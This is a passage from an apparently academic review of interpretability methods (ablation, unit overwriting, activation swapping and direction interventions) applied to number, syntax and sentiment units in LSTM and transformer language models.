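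Removing the first set therefore showed that these heads matter, but not that the model does this work only there. In the older Mamba-1, where channels have separate gates, the activations identified the important channels more reliably. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a gate pushes each head to serve several purposes. If so, an LSTM should resemble Mamba-1 more closely, because each of its units has its own gates.

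*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that the retrieval of information from earlier text is similarly spread across components. A transformer with only one head left for retrieval kept 98% of its score on a multiple-choice test, while a Mamba model needed four such heads to keep 86%. Removing a single unit is less informative when more components share a function, so a method that worked for grammatical number in LSTMs may reveal less in newer recurrent networks such as Mamba.

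Tests of the intact Italian model provide evidence against a second store of number. If one or two units carry number over long distances, the model should fail when it has to remember two numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this with sentences such as *Il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita* ("The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids"). The model has to remember the number of "son" until "avoids" and, in the meantime, the number of "girl" until "loves".

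When the two subjects differed in number, the model did worse than chance on the inner verb but better than chance on the outer one, even though the outer subject is further from its verb. Unit 815 kept the number of the outer subject throughout. Without the phrase "next to the fathers", the inner verb directly follows its subject, and the model did better than chance on that verb, presumably because of its short-range units.

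This prediction came from the ablation results, but testing it didn't require damaging the network, so artefacts of ablation can't explain its success. Its success doesn't rule out a duplicate unit that always holds the same grammatical number as unit 815, because such a unit wouldn't help the network with a second subject.

### General damage

Removing a unit can also lower agreement accuracy by making the whole model worse. Suppose a unit helps the network track where a sentence began. Without it, the model may do badly on verbs, pronouns and closing brackets, and a researcher who tests only verbs could mistake the unit for one that tracks grammatical number.

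A drop in performance after a component is removed may reveal little about what that component does, because removing any of a model's many components can cause one. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, divided the activity of a small Mamba model into 768 parts. They selected parts whose activity varied strongly and kept those whose removal substantially worsened next-word prediction. This left 668 parts, or 87% of the total.

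The remedy is to test the damaged model on tasks that the unit shouldn't affect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture* did this for sets of neurons in six large language models. It selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured how altering them affected other tasks. Altering the neurons selected for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks outside language by less than 0.5%. Those neurons are therefore specific to language, but comparing language tasks with other tasks can't show that they are specific to grammatical number.

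The English number units pass several tests of this kind. Removing either one leaves short-distance agreement largely intact and clearly affects only one number, singular or plural. General damage would be unlikely to produce two units with opposite patterns. But Lakretz and colleagues report only the effects on agreement. They could also have measured the change in the probability of ordinary words unrelated to number, accuracy on other tasks that need a long memory, and the effect on pronouns such as "themselves", whose number matches that of an earlier noun. If removing the plural unit affected pronouns too, that would support calling it a "plural unit" rather than a "plural verb unit".

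Removing a unit may harm one category more than another because the test words also differ in some other way, such as length. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed units one at a time from networks trained to repeat words. In networks with different starting weights, only two to four units affected performance by more than 20%. In each network, removing the unit with the largest effect made performance depend on word length. If the plural nouns in such an experiment were longer than the singular ones, removing this unit could harm plurals more and make it look like a plural unit. Matching the singular and plural nouns for length would remove that difference, but the effect of length would remain.

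## Overwriting the unit and tracing its connections

Ablation shows that the model's predictions depend on a unit. Overwriting also tests whether the unit tracks the category it is named for. The researcher uses that category to predict which way the output should change, then sets the unit to a chosen value while the model runs. If unit 776 stands for the plural, giving it its usual plural value after "the boy" should make "greet" more probable than "greets". Giving it its usual singular value after "the boys" should do the opposite.

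Overwriting distinguishes the invented units P and Q, whereas zero ablation had the same effect on accuracy in both networks. P is at −0.9 after every subject, while Q is at −0.9 after singular subjects and at 0 after plural ones. Suppose a researcher overwrites each unit with its average after subjects of the other grammatical number. P's value stays the same, so the verb does too. In Q's network, the score for "greet" minus the score for "greets" goes from −0.9 to 0.9 after singular subjects and from 0.9 to −0.9 after plural ones, so the verb form changes in both cases.

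The result of overwriting a unit depends on the chosen value. Setting P to 0 would also turn "greets" into "greet" after singular subjects, although P carries no information about number. Many units with some connection to the verb could change it if set to extreme enough values. A changed verb therefore supports the name "plural unit" only if the unit normally takes the new value after plural subjects.

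### The sentiment unit at +1 and −1

Radford and colleagues generated text from their review model while holding the sentiment unit's hidden state at 1 or −1 at every step. They printed five random samples for each setting. With the unit at 1, the reviews praise products including a pair of trousers and a hammock. With the unit at −1, they complain about a blank package and a broken product, though three of the five begin with praise ("Great little item").

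Unlike feature removal, the generation test changes the language model itself, and the samples suggest that the unit affects the text the model generates. But Radford and colleagues don't report a success rate or a comparison with other units.

Product reviews tend to be favourable, so the negative samples are better evidence than the positive ones. Suppose four in five of the model's reviews are positive without any intervention. Five positive samples in a row would then occur by chance about a third of the time, but at least four negative ones out of five would occur less than 1% of the time. This is fair evidence of an effect, but ten reviews are too few to show how large or reliable it is. They also can't show that the effect is specific to this unit. Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that predicted sentiment about as well, and holding one of those at −1 might produce negative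 reviews too.

The values 1 and −1 are also slightly outside the unit's range, and its activation doesn't stay constant in ordinary text. A stronger test would set the unit to its average values in positive and negative reviews, generate several hundred texts at each value, and have people rate them without knowing which value was used. Repeating this with other units would provide the missing comparison.

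### Changing tense, number and gender in translations

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) reports success rates for overwriting units in LSTM translation models. The researchers trained models with 500 units per layer on United Nations documents. In each model, one LSTM (the encoder) reads the English sentence, and another (the decoder) uses the encoder's states to write the translation.

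They first found the encoder units that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then ran the encoder as usual and, before the decoder started, changed those units at the word in question to

new value = m₁ + β(m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average for the original property, such as past tense, and m₂ is its average for the intended one. Setting β = −1 gives the unit the value m₂, and a more negative β pushes it further in the same direction. A change counted as a success if the corresponding word in the translation had the intended property.

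The table gives the results for tense in the English–Spanish model, where they changed only the most predictive unit.

| Intended change | Intended tense | Original tense | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
| present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

The original tense survived in only 7% or 8% of cases, so counting only lost tenses, as in an ablation, would have given a success rate above 90% in both directions. The stricter count shows that the intervention often removed one tense without producing the other. Some of these translations might have lost or changed the tense without the intervention, so the unmodified model's counts would be a useful baseline.

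At the best success rate for tense, translation quality fell by about 2 points on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. Number and gender were harder to control. Changing the five best units for each property succeeded 37% of the time for number and 21% for gender, and changing more units didn't help. Bau and colleagues suggest that the encoder spreads these properties over more units.

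For gender, the Spanish vocabulary is another possible explanation. A noun such as *partes* ("parties") is always feminine, so the decoder must choose a different noun to produce a masculine translation. In one example, *las partes interesadas* becomes *los partidos*, followed by a misspelled adjective. The success rate therefore depends partly on whether a suitable synonym exists. The decoder can also read number and gender from the encoder's states at the other words, which the intervention does not change.

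Their examples, which they admit are cherry-picked, show the effect of increasing the value. When they set a number unit to 0.125, the Spanish translation of "The interested parties" changed from plural to singular. At 0.5, the translation was *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but makes no sense. To change the tense of one sentence, they used values of −20 in French and −50 in Chinese. The encoder's hidden states always lie between −1 and 1, so the tense examples show that the unit can influence tense, but not that it does so at its ordinary values.

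### Learning which units to overwrite

Testing units one at a time can miss sets that work only together. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm to choose both the units and their new values. They applied it to the Gulordava model, whose hidden state h it replaces with

ĥ = (1 − m)∘h + m∘b

The list m contains a 1 for every unit to overwrite and a 0 for every other unit, and b contains the new values. Training adjusts both lists to reverse the model's ranking of the two verb forms. One penalty keeps the number of overwritten units small, and another discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

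They trained the intervention on 11,000 sentences built from the templates of Lakretz and colleagues and tested it on 1,000 more. In a second task, they tried to flip the pronoun in sentences such as "The economist [verb] because he/she". They overwrote the units either once, at the subject, or at every word before the prediction.

| Prediction to flip | Where they overwrote the units | Flipped | Average number of units | Change in all predictions |
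|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb number | subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 |
| verb number | every word | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 |
| pronoun | subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 |
| pronoun | every word | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the altered predictions, averaged over all positions. A value of 0.075 means that words the original model would produce become about 7% less likely on average (geometric mean). Some of this divergence comes from the verb or pronoun, where the overwrite is meant to change the prediction.

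When the search overwrote units at every word, all 25 runs selected unit 776, but only 44% selected unit 988, the other unit that ablation had found. Every run also selected units 79 and 498 of the first layer, although neither had stood out when ablated alone. In five models with different starting weights, overwriting an average of 4.7 units at the subject flipped 88.7% of verbs, so such small sets are not unique to the released model.

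Overwriting only at the subject selected quite different units. For verb number, all six units chosen in at least one run belong to the first layer, so neither 776 nor 988 is among them. This may be because changing a unit's hidden state at one word leaves its cell state untouched, and the LSTM computes the next hidden state from the cell state. If unit 776 stores the subject's number, the original number would then return at the next word. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the selected units set up the memory of number, while other units or cell states store it.

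The success rates don't show that the model normally uses these units in this way, because the algorithm may choose any value that flips the prediction. Unit 776 received −1.00 for one direction of change and 0.52 for the other, but Lakretz and colleagues report that its activity is negative between subject and verb. (De Cao and colleagues list −1.00 under "singular". This fits the earlier findings if the heading refers to the verb the model originally preferred, since strongly negative values of unit 776 favour plural verbs.)

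The pronoun results show more clearly that a unit can be part of a successful intervention without encoding the category. When units were overwritten at the subject, every run selected unit 288, with an average value of −1.00 for "he" and −0.89 for "she". Because these values are so close, the unit's value can hardly determine which pronoun the model chooses. It may instead make the model easier to sway in either direction.

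De Cao and colleagues measured side effects only on short sentences made from a few templates, so their conclusion that the units play no other discernible role is too strong. Their test could miss a unit's effect on closing brackets or on whether pronouns are singular or plural.

### Swapping in a value from a matched sentence

Value swapping avoids having to invent a value. To test unit 776, a researcher could proceed as follows.

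1. Run the model on "the boys near the car" and record the unit's value at each word.
2. Run it on "the boy near the car", replacing the unit's value at each word with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now prefers "greet" to "greets".
4. Repeat the test in the other direction, and with other units as a comparison.

The sentences have the same length and differ only in the subject's number, so each recorded value comes from the corresponding position. The unit takes each of these values in ordinary processing, unlike a hidden state of −50. Another option is to swap the cell state once, at the subject, since the unit can then carry the new value forward by itself.

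But a swap can still put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which all natural states lie within a certain distance of a centre. For example, if the natural states of two units all lie within 1 of zero, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both qualify, since each is about 0.91 from zero. Moving the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the natural range at 1.27 from zero, even though each unit's value is normal on its own.

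The two English number units are a likely example. Suppose the singular unit is at −0.9 and the plural unit near 0 after "the boy", and the reverse after "the boys". Swapping only the plural unit's value into "the boy" puts both units at −0.9, as though the subject were singular and plural at once. The verb depends on which unit affects the output more. If the verb stays singular, the singular unit may have outweighed the plural one. Swapping both units together restores a normal combination, at least for this pair.

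An abnormal state isn't always harmful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses work on telling harmless cases from harmful ones. It also cites a finding that the estimated effect of a swap includes interactions between components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the two states. That is a good reason to keep the matched sentences as similar as possible.

### One unit or a direction across many

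Researchers can also intervene on a direction across many units. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the subject's number from an LSTM language model's states, then used the probes to adjust those states while the model processed difficult sentences. The model's agreement accuracy rose considerably. Number information spread over many units can therefore affect the verb, so a successful intervention on one unit doesn't rule out a role for the others.

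The most detailed comparison for sentiment comes from work on transformers. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a sentiment direction using template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible". They estimated it in several ways, including taking the weights of a logistic regression probe, drawing a line between the centres of two clusters of adjectives, and searching for the direction with the largest effect on the prediction. They then swapped the state's value along that direction between a positive and a negative text, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged.

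The table shows how often this flipped the prediction of Pythia-1.4b, a small transformer, in each method's best layer. The Stanford phrases are those the model had classified correctly.

| Direction | Template reviews | Stanford phrases |
|---|---|---|
| search for the largest effect | 100% | 53.5% |
| probe weights | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| random | 0% | 0.6% |

Tigges and colleagues report a success rate and a comparison, both of which were missing from the test of the LSTM's sentiment unit. The probe's direction worked well on the template reviews but flipped only about one in six of the Stanford phrases, so a direction that works well for detecting a category may not be the best one for changing it.

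They also removed the direction from a larger model, Pythia-2.8b, by fixing the activation along it at its mean at every word and in every layer. On Stanford sentences that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. On correctly classified film reviews, it fell from 100% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison used random directions, not single units, so it doesn't show how much removing the best single unit would have lowered accuracy.

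Overwriting a direction, unlike overwriting a single unit, can change the verb by activating a unit that the model never uses to signal number. Suppose unit a is 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones but has no effect on the verb. Unit b is always 0, but changing it would change the verb. Now take the direction that weights a and b equally. In a singular sentence, the state (a, b) is (−1, 0). Swapping in the plural sentence's value along this direction moves the state to (0, 1), which activates b and flips the verb.

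Swapping a or b alone would leave the verb unchanged, because a has no effect on it and swapping b would replace 0 with 0. Single-unit swaps therefore give the right answer here. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is in practice.

Work from 2026 suggests that small sets of single neurons can also control a transformer. In Pythia-1b, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reduces the agreement mechanism to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between words. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient for agreement as the full set of components considered, which had about 6,000 times as many neurons. The paper doesn't claim the circuit is complete, since components outside it also carry information about grammatical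 number. Arora and colleagues also changed small sets of neurons in a task where the model is given a city and has to name the capital of its state. Some of these neurons encoded the intermediate step, the state, and changing them changed the answer.

The best choice may also depend on the category. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined 768 neurons of a multilingual transformer trained to classify emotions. Activations that varied with joy were spread over many neurons, while a few neurons stood out sharply for sadness. They suggest that sadness has a more localized code, but measured only activations and left interventions to later work. Overwriting the few sadness neurons would show whether the classifier's decision depends on them.

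### From the number units to the verb

Interventions show that units 776 and 988 affect which verb form the model predicts, and the model's weights help explain how. Both units are in the second layer, so their hidden states go directly to the output layer. Lakretz and colleagues plotted the weights from each unit to the singular and plural forms of all the verbs in their sentences. The singular and plural weights were clearly separate for units 776 and 988, but not for two arbitrarily chosen units, 651 and 1300.

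The signs of the weights also match the recorded activations. After a singular subject, the singular unit has a strongly negative activation, and its weights to singular verbs are also negative. Their product is positive, so the unit raises the scores of singular verbs. For example, with an activation of −0.9 and a weight of −2, it would add 1.8 to the score for "greets". The plural unit does the same for plural verbs.

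A useful number unit must also store the subject's number and protect it from later nouns. Lakretz and colleagues worked out how the gates could do this and checked the gate values in sentences with subjects like "the boy near the cars". At the subject, the forget gate clears the old content, and the input gate opens if the subject has the number that the unit tracks. Between subject and verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the noun "cars" has little effect. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and passes the stored number on.

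Both units followed this plan, except that the input gate was still slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

### The syntax unit

The gates can work this way only if they receive a signal that the verb is still to come. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained an L2-regularized regression to predict syntactic depth from the hidden states of all the units. It predicted depth in new sentences with an R² of 0.85. They then selected the units whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the mean.

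Large weights can belong to suppressors, so the researchers also ablated the selected units together and compared the effect with ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. Agreement accuracy fell significantly more than with the random sets on the Wikipedia sentences (p = 0.024) and in three of the four controlled conditions with an attractor. In the fourth, "the boys near the car", the result was borderline (p = 0.052). This shows that the group matters for agreement, but it doesn't show which units in the group matter.

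Only unit 1150, whose activity stays positive from subject to verb, had an easily interpretable role. The other selected units showed no easily interpretable pattern and did not clearly interact with the number units. A cut-off on the regression weights alone would have given all the selected units the same label.

Lakretz and colleagues then compared unit 1150's weights onto the number units' gates with other units' weights onto the same gates. They scaled each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity, because a large weight from a nearly inactive unit has little effect. The table gives the z-scores of the weights from unit 1150.

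| Receiving gate | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Suppose its weights to the forget and input gates are 4 and −4, and the gates' other inputs cancel out. At an activation of 0.9, the forget gate is at 0.97 and the input gate at 0.03. After five words, a number unit still has 87% of its original cell state, plus small additions. When unit 1150 falls to −0.9 after the verb, the forget gate drops to 0.03 and the input gate rises to 0.97, so new content replaces almost all of the old.

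The two number units also tend to close each other's input and forget gates, because the weights between them are positive but their activity is negative. Lakretz and colleagues call this mutual inhibition. It should help keep the units from signalling singular and plural at once.

This account of unit 1150 rests on weights and recorded activations, and overwriting the unit's value could test it. If the researcher sets unit 1150 to a negative value at the second "the" in "the boys near the car", the change will affect the number units' gates at the next word, "car". The number units should then replace the plural with the singular, and the model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet". Holding unit 1150 positive after the verb should make the number units retain the old subject's number into the next clause. Zero ablation is a weaker test, because zero lies between the positive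 values that keep the stored number and the negative values that replace it. This may be why ablating unit 1150 alone did not have an exceptional effect, whereas ablating either number unit did.

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) found that unit 1150 affects far more than grammatical number. It has more strong connections to other units' input and forget gates than any other unit analysed in the second layer. "Syntax unit" is therefore a better name than "agreement unit", though the unit's other connections may serve purposes that nobody has identified.

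They also measured how long each unit retains earlier text. They ran the same passage after its real context and after random ones, and counted the words until the difference in the unit's activation had halved. This took about seven words for unit 1150 and about three for the number units. Number units can carry number over longer distances than this, but the shared passage usually began after a comma and "and", where a new subject often follows and a number unit should replace its content. A number unit's memory probably lasts as long as the sentence requires, not for a fixed number of words.

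### Do gates push concepts into single units?

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their model stored sentiment so neatly in one unit, and named the LSTM's unit-by-unit gates as one possible cause.

Suppose the network has to keep the subject's number N while it replaces the current depth D. If one unit stores N and another stores D, the network can set the first forget gate to 1 and the second to 0. If the units store N + D and N − D instead, no setting of the forget gates will clear D and keep N. The network would have to compute the change in D and then add the right amount to each unit through the candidate values. This is possible but more complicated, so training may be more likely to produce separate units.

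Hahn and Baroni's boundary units fit this idea. The best units in their LSTMs tracked word ends more closely than the best ones in simple recurrent networks, which have no gates. But the two kinds of network differ in other ways, so gates may not be the cause. The small sets of number and gender units in the Italian and French LSTMs also fit, but those studies didn't test networks without gates.

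Transformers are evidence that a few units can account for most of a model's agreement behaviour without recurrent gates. Pythia-1b has no such gates, yet 18 of its neurons and one attention head reproduce most of its agreement behaviour. But a nonlinear function acts on each of its neurons separately, as tanh does in an LSTM, so the broader idea that any unit-by-unit operation favours single units could still be right.

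Gates aren't sufficient for single-unit storage either. Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units to repeat symbols. The gates in these networks also act on each unit separately, yet the networks stored the symbols across many units, along directions or at different scales. The Gulordava model keeps the subject's number in two units over long distances but spreads short-distance number across at least ten. Perhaps gates make single-unit storage more likely mainly for information that the network has to protect while other content changes. Tense and gender in translation are a poor test of this, because the decoder can access every word's state.

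The connections between units may also vary between designs. In the Gulordava model, Chien and colleagues found that units with longer memories tended to have a greater number of strong connections to other units' gates (r = 0.31). They did not find this relationship in a gated recurrent unit model or in an LSTM with only 100 units per layer, although both also had few units with long memories. Their analysis of these two models was preliminary, but it is a reason not to expect a hub like unit 1150 in every recurrent network.

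One could test the conjecture directly by training two LSTMs on the same text. The gates would act on single units in the first, as usual, and on fixed mixtures of units in the second, with everything else unchanged. If gates cause the alignment, grammatical number should line up with single units in the first network and with the gated mixtures in the second. If tanh causes it, number should line up with single units in both.
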